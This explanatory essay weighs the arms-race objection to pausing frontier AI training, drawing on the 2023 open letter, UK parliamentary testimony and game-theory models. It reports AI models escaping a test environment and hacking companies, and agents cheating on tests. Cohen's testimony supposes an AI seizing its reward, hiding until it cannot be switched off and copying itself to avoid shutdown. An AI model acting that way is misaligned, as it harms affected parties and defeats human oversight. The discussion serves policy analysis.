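# Is a pause in training frontier AI models feasible? The arms-race objection and the warnings to UK MPs

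## What a pause would mean, and the objection to it

A pause in AI development, as debated since 2023, is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level of size or capability. It would affect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies able to build them. Most AI research and the use of existing products would continue. The most common reply is the arms-race objection, which holds that a pause by some would let others gain ground, so it should not or will not happen. Ministers and company heads use versions of this objection against quite different proposals, so the proposals need to be distinguished first.

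### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a network of many simple calculating units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Instead of programming its abilities by hand, developers run examples through the network, and software adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars and requires specialist staff, chips and data centres.

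The usual measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the power used by a million US homes, takes about two years to build.

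Few organisations can keep up with that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are, or belong to, American companies. Epoch's median estimates of the computing power each used in December 2025 range from the equivalent of 615,000 to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a pause could work through the cloud providers as well as the developers, and both groups are small.

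### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known demand for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

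"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define, because nobody can measure a model's power before it exists. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested training compute as a proxy, so the pause could cover any training run above a set threshold. That proxy was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and argues that a cap on computing power would not pause AI development at all, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under the cap. A full pause would have to address those sources of progress too.

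The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Within about ten days the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, though it admitted that some people had maliciously added false names early on. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

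No leading developer stopped. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the reason that has lasted best. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an interviewer asked him why Google could not just email its engineers and tell them to pause. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai replied, adding that nothing effective could happen without governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman criticised the letter for leaving out important safety issues. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". That seemed close to what the signatories wanted, but Altman was describing a product schedule, made no promise, and offered nothing that a competitor could check.

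Six months on, work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), which also credits the letter with making fear of AI respectable and helping to push governments towards regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the journalist Reed Albergotti in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make the conversation legitimate. Tegmark described the companies' behaviour to The Guardian (2023) as a "race to the bottom", a competition in which each party lowers its safety standards because its rivals may lower theirs.

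The public appeal in 2023 did not stop anyone, but it had no enforcement and gave companies no way to see what the others were doing. No government tried the moratorium that the signatories had named as the fallback, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a law or a treaty would work better.

### Four different demands

By 2026 many more people inside the industry were calling for restraint, but most of them were no longer asking for a pause. There are now four different demands, and journalists often treat them as one.

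A **pause** stops training above a threshold for a time, while **pacing** slows the growth of AI capability without stopping training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes pacing as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the more cautious "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down later, if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause".

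A **ban on superintelligence** is a legal prohibition, with no fixed end, on building AI that exceeds humans in every area. The Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for one in autumn 2025. Its signatories, 134,015 by the institute's count, want the prohibition to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. They include Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*). Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the US and the UK now have the same aim.

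A ban on superintelligence is in principle less restrictive than a pause, because it would still allow the next training run, but in practice the difference may be small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a staged international halt, points out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Anyone enforcing a ban would therefore have to set the limit well short of superintelligence, and depending on where they set it, the ban could closely resemble a very long pause.

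The remaining demand is for **stricter safety rules without any slowing**: risk assessments, testing, audits and duties to report incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026) argued for public protection, pointing to AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. Such rules can be separated from limits on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation that put risk assessment and auditing under different headings from "speed limits" and pacing. Still, a strict enough rule can stop a developer, as Tegmark argued to Albergotti in 2023 by comparing AI to medicines. If a company must first prove that its product is safe, it has to wait until it can. The arms-race objection has little force against a rule that adds a week of paperwork, but it gains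 force as the likely delay grows.

### Alone, on condition, or together

Who else has to stop matters as much as what stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops regardless of what others do. This happened on a small scale in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted some aspects of training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) were still on hold in mid-August while smaller work continued. So a company can pause some training alone. But this was a partial, two-week stoppage after an accident, much shorter than six months, and we can infer little from it about whether a company could hold out while competitors released better products.

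A conditional pause is a promise to stop if named others do the same. Anthropic took this position in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a report about AI systems doing more of the work of building their successors. The company would slow down or pause only if other frontier labs verifiably did so too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Anthropic conceded that one lab could stop immediately, but said this would mainly "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in *What's Happening Now*). Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries on 6 December 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he opposed any American pause unless it was part of a global one that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try".

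In a coordinated pause, several developers or countries pause together under an agreement or law. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause of this kind that included all key actors. A much more detailed version is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which the economist Gan (2026) summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

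Conditional promises to pause can produce a coordinated pause if their conditions match and each party can see what the others are doing. Without that visibility, a party can make such a promise and never have to act on it, because the condition is never met.

### The objection, premise by premise

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, stated the objection in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Companies have their own version of the objection, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. The full argument needs five premises.

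1. **Rivals will continue.** If one developer or country stops, the others will keep training. There is fresh testimony for this. At a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown with the words "Development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. An adviser's remark on a panel is not state policy, however, and it answers a call to slow down, not an offer of a deal. Whether rivals would go on regardless depends on when racing pays and when it does not.

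2. **The pausing party loses its lead.** A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months is too short for others to catch up. Gan offers some support with a mathematical model in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. The follower had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. Gan's numbers illustrate a scenario and do not measure any real country, so the question remains how much ground a pausing developer would lose.

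3. **The world is then less safe or less free.** This does not follow from a change of leader alone. The new leader must be worse in some way, either more careless or more inclined to use AI for repression. Staying ahead must also keep the old leader careful, which is why it matters what UK MPs were told about a race to the bottom, and whether competition has in fact lowered safety standards.

4. **Agreement cannot be reached.** The evidence here is what AI companies have agreed to do together, what governments have agreed and refused, and what earlier moratoria and treaties show. What the UK could do alone matters too, as a test of whether a country outside the two leading powers has any influence over a bargain between them.

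5. **An agreement, if reached, could not be checked.** A party that expects secret cheating has the same reason to keep training as one with no agreement at all. For Gan, mutual restraint answers the objection only if each country can discover a secret advance and respond in time. Everything then turns on how a pause could be checked.

The claims about rivals, lead and harm are enough to argue against a unilateral pause, but not against a coordinated one, in which the rivals would stop too. To argue against any pause, a critic also has to show that agreement is out of reach or that nobody could police it. Bessent skips this step in his remark, treating China's refusal as fixed when the point of negotiating would be to change it. In 2023 Tegmark disputed that China would refuse. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down harder on its own technology companies than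 Washington had, and would fear any company that might build something able to overthrow it. This is an outsider's inference about Chinese interests, and Gao's words count against it, but it shows that the premise that China would refuse needs evidence.

### "It will not happen" and "it would do harm"

Speakers also conflate two conclusions. A pause may be infeasible, meaning that it will not happen, or undesirable, meaning that it would do harm if it did. Pichai's answer in 2023 was about feasibility, because he could not see how to pause without governments. Bessent's "can't" sounds like the same claim, but his reason is that a pause would harm the United States. Washington does have some power to hold companies back. Nolan notes that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, although that order concerned finished models and not training.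 Amodei makes both claims together, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Some arguments against a pause have nothing to do with rivals. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A long pause would also delay any benefits the technology might bring, for instance in medicine. Evidence about China or inspections cannot settle these objections, because they would apply even if every country signed an agreement and kept it.

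People who think a joint pause is desirable but currently infeasible have good reason to start developing ways to verify one. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, who want the option of slowing down later, have asked for much the same tools. People who expect a joint pause to do harm don't have that reason, however good inspections become.

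## What UK MPs were told about a race to the bottom

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks before the open letter, an Oxford professor told British MPs that competition was already making the largest technology companies less cautious. This testimony was evidence against the arms-race objection's assumption that today's leading developers will stay careful as long as they stay ahead. Computer Weekly reported the warning in *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*.

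### The hearing of 25 January 2023

The Commons Science and Technology Committee is a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that takes evidence and publishes recommendations. It began an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first public hearing opened with Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and co-founder of the AI company Mind Foundry, and Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student working on the dangers of very capable AI. The transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), numbers each question and uses the name "Michael Osborne". Osborne's college, Exeter, uses the name Maike Osborne, as in Mumby (2023), *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee*.

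Osborne first raised competition unprompted, when the chair, Greg Clark, asked for a definition of "transformative AI" (Q24). After giving one, Osborne described the "quite worrying development of arms races". Osborne said that Google had called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had stated publicly that it was willing to "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools, because of competitive pressure from OpenAI. Osborne concluded that the big companies thought AI so valuable that they would "throw away some of the safeguards that they have historically assumed".

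The subject came up again at Q46, when the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked which one factor would matter most to the future of AI. Osborne chose regulation and said the aim should be to prevent an arms race. He said a "massive" one was already under way between the United States and China and among technology firms. He recommended adopting the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm before the proof is complete, and trying to "play for as much time as we can".

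Clark pointed out that "arms race" is a metaphor and asked what it literally meant (Q47). Osborne replied that it is hardly a metaphor between states, because AI can control drones and interpret satellite images, and the first country to master a technique may gain an enormous strategic advantage. Companies compete for commercial advantage, he said, since the first to build a really sophisticated AI might eliminate its competitors. He feared that such a technology might also eliminate human life.

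An arms race need not be a race to the bottom. Two countries could compete to build the better military AI and still both test it thoroughly, since an unreliable weapon is of little use to its owner. Osborne's only example of slipping standards was a company, and neither witness named a government that had relaxed its safety rules for fear of China. The testimony is therefore much stronger evidence that competition lowers safety standards among companies than among governments.

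### The button on Mars

Cohen was more worried about where the race would end. At Q28 he told the committee that superhuman AI, meaning AI better than people at pretty much any task, could kill everyone. He compared training AI to training an animal with treats. A dog will perform for treats until it finds the treat cupboard, and a bear would probably take the bag by force. He argued that an AI much cleverer than its trainers would get the most reward by seizing control of the reward itself. It would then use all the energy it could to keep that control, leaving none for people.

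One MP, Stephen Metcalfe, called the scenario unrealistic and suggested pulling the plug. Cohen answered that a system that clever would avoid raising alarm while people could still switch it off, and might first copy itself onto a machine nobody knew about.

Bell took the danger more seriously but doubted that regulation could prevent it. That would surely need global rules, he said at Q44, and even then nobody would have to follow them. These doubts reflect two premises of the arms-race objection, that agreement cannot be reached and that nobody could enforce it. Cohen replied with a thought experiment about a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but in fact kills everyone if pressed. "If everyone understands that, there is no space race for it," he said.

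According to the reply, there is no prize and so no reason to race. This holds only if everyone believes the label on the button, because a government that half believes it still has some reason to set out for Mars. Developing advanced AI also brings products and military uses along the way, which a trip to a deadly button would not.

When Bell put the same problem to Osborne at Q45, Osborne pointed to nuclear weapons. The world had been "pretty good" at regulating their use for several decades, even though a country that used them successfully would gain a similar strategic advantage. If governments came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, Osborne said, "perhaps" they could arrive at similar frameworks. Whether the comparison holds is a historical question, but both witnesses were betting that persuading governments of the danger would make agreement possible. Neither explained how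 one country would check that another was keeping to the agreement.

Neither Cohen nor Osborne asked for a pause in training. Cohen wanted regulators to prohibit what he called at Q30 "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". These systems build an internal picture of how the world works and use it to plan far ahead. Systems that only make predictions, or that imitate people, could continue, and he thought they would still bring extraordinary economic value. Regulators would examine the design of the training algorithm and would not need to decipher the finished model. His proposal is closer to a permanent ban on one kind of AI than to a temporary stop. Osborne did ask for delay, but he did not specify a threshold, a length of time or a mechanism.

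Even so, a witness on the second panel that same morning made a case against stopping. Manish Patel, chief executive of the healthcare AI company Jiva.ai, favoured stricter regulation for AI that was approaching human intelligence, but at Q82 he presented a halt as both undesirable and infeasible. He said that if Britain was to keep its edge "we cannot stop people doing certain things", and that he didn't see how anyone could stop research there anyway. At Q90 Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association, said that a "very pro-innovation approach" would show companies around the world what to expect if they came to Britain. She also wanted British rules to be compatible with other countries' rules, which limits how far the UK could undercut them. Still, her answer shows how governments, as well as firms, can be tempted to compete by lowering standards.

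### How much the warning proves

Neither panel used the words "race to the bottom" in its oral answers. They come from Computer Weekly, which paraphrased Osborne as calling the arms race the start of "a race to the bottom in terms of safeguards and standards". This is a fair summary of what Osborne said about companies, because the term describes a firm accepting more risk under pressure from a rival. The headline's "AI arms race to the bottom" is less precise because it combines the military contest with the commercial one.

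The warning was expert opinion supported by one public example. Osborne plainly understood the technology, but was describing Google's release decisions from outside the company. Osborne cited no document, no safety test that Google had dropped and no product that it had released too early. A company's statement that it is willing to take more risk is good evidence that it is under pressure, but weaker evidence that its standards have fallen. To measure a fall, the committee would have needed figures such as the weeks of testing before each release in the years before and after ChatGPT, and nobody offered it any.

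Both witnesses also acknowledged how little they could forecast. Osborne called prediction "a mug's game". Cohen gave a small chance that dangerous superhuman AI would arrive within five years, and some chance that it would not arrive for another 60. That range gives legislators little idea of how long they have to act.

### Google, Microsoft and BT reply

Four weeks later, the committee had a chance to ask Google about the claim. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February records a panel of Jen Gennai, Google's director of responsible innovation, Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK and Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer. Bell, who chaired that day, asked Joseph whether there was an arms race, remarking that two competitors were sitting next to him. No MP asked Gennai whether Google had changed the level of risk it would accept.

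Joseph thought it was "very much an arms race" that had been running for 10 if not 20 years. He listed the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent alongside the American ones, and mentioned that Baidu's share price had risen 15% the day before, after it announced plans to build large language models into its search results. He agreed with Osborne's description, but Osborne wanted to slow the race down, whereas Joseph wanted Britain to enter it, with national investment in language models so that the country would not be "left behind".

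The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who sat with Joseph on the government's AI Council, made a similar argument on the next panel. She said at Q144 that Britain should keep moving quickly and that "Now is not the time to stop." She was talking about national AI strategy, and nobody had yet proposed a pause in training. She also told MPs that, the last she had heard, a Chinese model called Wu Dao was more powerful than GPT, though she admitted that information was hard to get out of China. Second-hand impressions like this are weak evidence of how close a rival is.

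Gennai described Google's response to ChatGPT as a continuation of its "steady drumbeat" of adding AI to products while testing it. Her team tried to make each product violate each of the company's ethical principles, such as fairness. Google then released products in phases, and users found further faults. The team also checked the training data, the model and its output. This does not directly answer Osborne's charge, because a company can keep every step of such a process and still spend less time on each step or act on fewer of the results. The committee did not ask about either possibility.

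Microsoft had recently announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and was adding ChatGPT's technology to its search engine, Bing, for a limited group of users. Milward agreed that a journalist's long conversation with the service had taken a concerning turn. But he argued that Microsoft could not develop such a thing in secret and then launch it, "because we will get it wrong". In his account, only real use exposes the faults, so the company lets in a few people, fixes problems fast and then lets in more. Osborne might well have called that moving fast and breaking things. Whether the approach is reasonable depends on how much damage a fault can do before engineers repair it. Quick repair is a reasonable policy for a chatbot that says something disturbing, but not for the kind of failure Cohen had described, because nobody would be in a position to repair anything afterwards.

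A month before the pause letter, Milward came close to stating the whole arms-race objection when he discussed China. The Labour MP Graham Stringer had asked at Q119 whether to worry about AI in the hands of a repressive government. Milward replied that "we cannot hold back the development of AI" in countries with high ethical standards, because those countries act as a counterweight to countries without such standards, and that "the West" had to stay ahead. He wanted Parliament to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone, which would rule out any limit on training. His argument may be right, but he was speaking for a company that had just invested billions in the leading developer.

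Cohen's proposal for a ban on long-term planners got little support from this panel. When Katherine Fletcher MP raised such systems at Q141, Milward said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and Joseph was not aware of BT building any. Gennai was not especially worried about loss of control, because people set an AI system's objective and monitor what it does. But Cohen's argument already assumes that people set the objective. Osborne had illustrated in January how such an objective can go wrong, with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog then started pushing children into the river, and before long it was rescuing them every other day.

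### The committee's verdict on a pause

*The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report by the renamed House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, set out MPs' first conclusions on 31 August 2023, five months after the open letter. It responded to the letter's central demand by saying, "We are unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable." It gave no reasons in that paragraph, but warned that established companies sometimes use regulation to protect themselves from newcomers. That is a reason to be wary of AI executives who ask for rules, but it has little to do with whether a pause would work.

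The committee doubted that a pause in training was feasible, but did not say that one would do harm. It urged ministers "to accelerate, not to pause, the establishment of a governance regime", and called for a tightly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament.

The interim report listed twelve challenges that AI governance must meet, but did not include a race between developers. Under the last, the "existential challenge", the committee repeated the Mars button and the nuclear comparison from the January hearing. It said a shared understanding of the risks, with inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, would be a "significant diplomatic and technical challenge". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had told MPs in July that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off.

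The committee discussed competition elsewhere in its report. It quoted Joseph on the long-running race in its chapter on the benefits of AI, and quoted him and Milward again on the geopolitical context, where the danger was that Britain or the West might fall behind. It recommended inviting as many countries as possible to the safety summit due that autumn, but it also wanted a separate forum in which liberal democracies could protect themselves against hostile states.

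The committee's view of the technology may partly explain why it spent so little time on a pause. It told readers not to think of AI as "something that creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Less than three years later, Anthropic reported that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, so at least part of that reassurance is out of date.

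### Pressure on testing time

Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the most precise account it heard of a race to the bottom. *Oral evidence* (2023) records his testimony on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit. Clifford said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it, mostly with its own staff. He thought this was responsible, but believed it had been possible only because OpenAI then had no significant competitor offering a similar chatbot. For the next version, he said, "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large", because the company would have no customers for it during testing.

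Clifford's argument is better than Osborne's because it names the safeguard under threat, gives a figure for it and makes a prediction that later releases could prove wrong. He also expected the next models to cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4, which would make each month of delay more expensive. His argument was still a forecast about incentives, and he had a reason to stress the problem because he was presenting the government's solution. Nine leading developers had agreed to work with a group of governments, including the G7 countries, to test new models for the most extreme risks before release. He said companies could not do all of this testing alone because they lack the state's knowledge of the worst cyber and biological threats.

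China had signed the summit's general declaration but was not part of the testing agreement. Clifford said that Western and Chinese AI companies served separate markets. Bell replied that this could change, and asked what China's absence meant for everyone else. Clifford stressed that he was no expert, but said China's existing rules for AI companies were "much more stringent than anything we have in the west", partly because its government censors speech. Strict censorship is different from safety regulation, and it does not mean that China would accept limits on training. But Clifford's answer weakens the claim that China is a reckless competitor that would profit from any Western restraint. He thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, but hoped that the two sides' standards might converge.

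Six months later, there were signs that the voluntary arrangement was struggling. On 28 May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its inquiry's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee noted reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, was having trouble getting access to them before release, and said this was "a major concern" if accurate. It did not establish whether competition was the cause, so the reports are consistent with Clifford's prediction but do not confirm it.

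MPs had also become more doubtful about international control. They wrote that a global governance regime for AI "may not be realistic nor desirable", even if cooperation brought economic and security benefits. This went further than their 2023 view, which questioned only whether a pause was deliverable, and it matters because a coordinated pause would need at least some international rules. They thought existential risk might not be an immediate concern, though governments should not ignore it. In 2023 they had wanted an AI bill in the next session of Parliament, but now they asked only that the next government be ready to legislate if the existing regulators and the companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

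## When racing pays and when it does not

The arms-race objection starts from the claim that if one side pauses, the other does better by carrying on. Whether this is true depends on how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much each side's racing raises the chance of one. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out the answer for any given set of numbers, but they need other evidence to judge which numbers are right.

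### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk. Two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. The leader gets a prize worth 100. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of leading, so it expects 50. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each side loses a further amount, D. A pause makes the eventual technology safer but not perfectly safe, so the chance of catastrophe is 2% if both pause, 8% if one races and 10% if both do.

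Suppose D is 100. If both developers pause, each expects 98% of 50 minus 2% of 100, or 47. If only one races, it expects 92% of 100 minus 8% of 100, or 84, while the one that paused expects −8 because it gains nothing and faces the same 8% chance of losing 100. If both race, each expects 90% of 50 minus 10% of 100, or 35. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 47, 47 | −8, 84 |
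| **A races** | 84, −8 | 35, 35 |

If B pauses, A gets 84 by racing and 47 by pausing. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and −8 by pausing. So A should race either way, and so should B. They end up with 35 each, when they could have had 47 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the AI companies' situation to one. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the comparison and traces it to the everyday argument that "if we don't build it, then they will".

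In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worthless, because each side gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep it. With these numbers, enforcing the pause with a fine of more than 43 on anyone who races would make pausing the better choice in every case.

### When a catastrophe is much worse than losing

Racing raises the chance of incurring D, so it becomes less attractive as D grows. If B pauses, A expects 49 − 0.02D from pausing and 92 − 0.08D from racing. These are equal when D is about 717. Above that, A should pause too. If B races, A expects −0.08D from pausing and 45 − 0.10D from racing, which are equal when D is 2,250. Above that, A should pause whatever B does.

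When D is between 717 and 2,250, each developer wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance problem or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With D at 1,000, each side gets 29 if both pause and −55 if both race, while a lone racer gets 12 and its paused rival −80. Both pausing and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides prefer the mutual pause, but each will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will. With D at 1,000, A should pause if it puts the chance that B will pause above 60%. That threshold is 85% with D at 800 and 6% with D at 2,000. Trust and verification matter more than punishment here, because a developer that can see its rival has stopped has no reason to keep racing.

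When D is above 2,250, neither side needs to trust the other, because each loses less by pausing even if the other races. With D at 3,000, A loses 240 by pausing while B races, and 255 by racing too. Michael Cohen's button on Mars is an extreme version of this case. The two sides do need a shared understanding of the risk, since a government that puts D much lower faces different payoffs and may still race.

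Once D passes 450, each side expects a net loss if both race. But until D reaches 2,250, each side still does better by racing if the other races. So companies may be racing even if they don't think the race is worth having.

The upper threshold also depends on the second racer adding to the danger. In the example, it raises the risk from 8% to 10%. If it added nothing, A would face an 8% chance of catastrophe whether it raced or not, so D would drop out of the comparison and A would always race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a result of this kind the "cancellation effect". In its model of a nearly winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most human mental work), the size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's decision to wait. A worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at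 an expected loss. This is a serious objection to the hope that fear alone will end the race. How far it applies depends on how much risk a second racer adds, which is a lot if rivals make each other hurry but may be very little if the leader's system alone decides everyone's fate.

The players can also change the prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be weaker than ideal, and that competition could weaken them further. The result would be a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if they were all careful, but none wants to be careful alone. They look for ways to help companies gain from cooperating instead. Sharing the winnings could make a large difference. If the winner in the worked example had to give the loser 30 of its 100, the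 threshold for pausing in reply to a pause would fall from 717 to 257, and the threshold for pausing regardless from 2,250 to 870.

### Many teams and degrees of caution

In reality there are more than two developers, and each chooses how careful to be, not just whether to stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

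A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the two balance:

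s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity (e) increases. It rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill count for more than corner-cutting. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values of e and μ, the chance of disaster is 80%. If there are only two teams and they halve their enmity to e = 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

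Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised by what happened when teams knew more. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that learns a rival is just behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nothing has no such reason to cut them. Ignorance is always safest in this model, although the order of the other two conditions can reverse when enmity is low. As an exception, adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

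These results are less discouraging for a pause than they look. At e = 1, a disaster is no worse than losing, which corresponds to D = 0 in the worked example. If a disaster would be far worse than losing, the relevant case is low enmity, where Armstrong and colleagues find much less danger. The teams also choose only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

### Which game are states playing?

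Several recent authors argue that the race to superintelligence only looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, because they think racing is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did. This would make cooperation strategically sound as well as desirable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers, expect racing to increase nuclear instability, and conclude that it is in nobody's interest. Both arguments depend on estimates of the prize and the danger, so a minister who rates the prize higher or the danger lower could accept the game theory and still favour racing.

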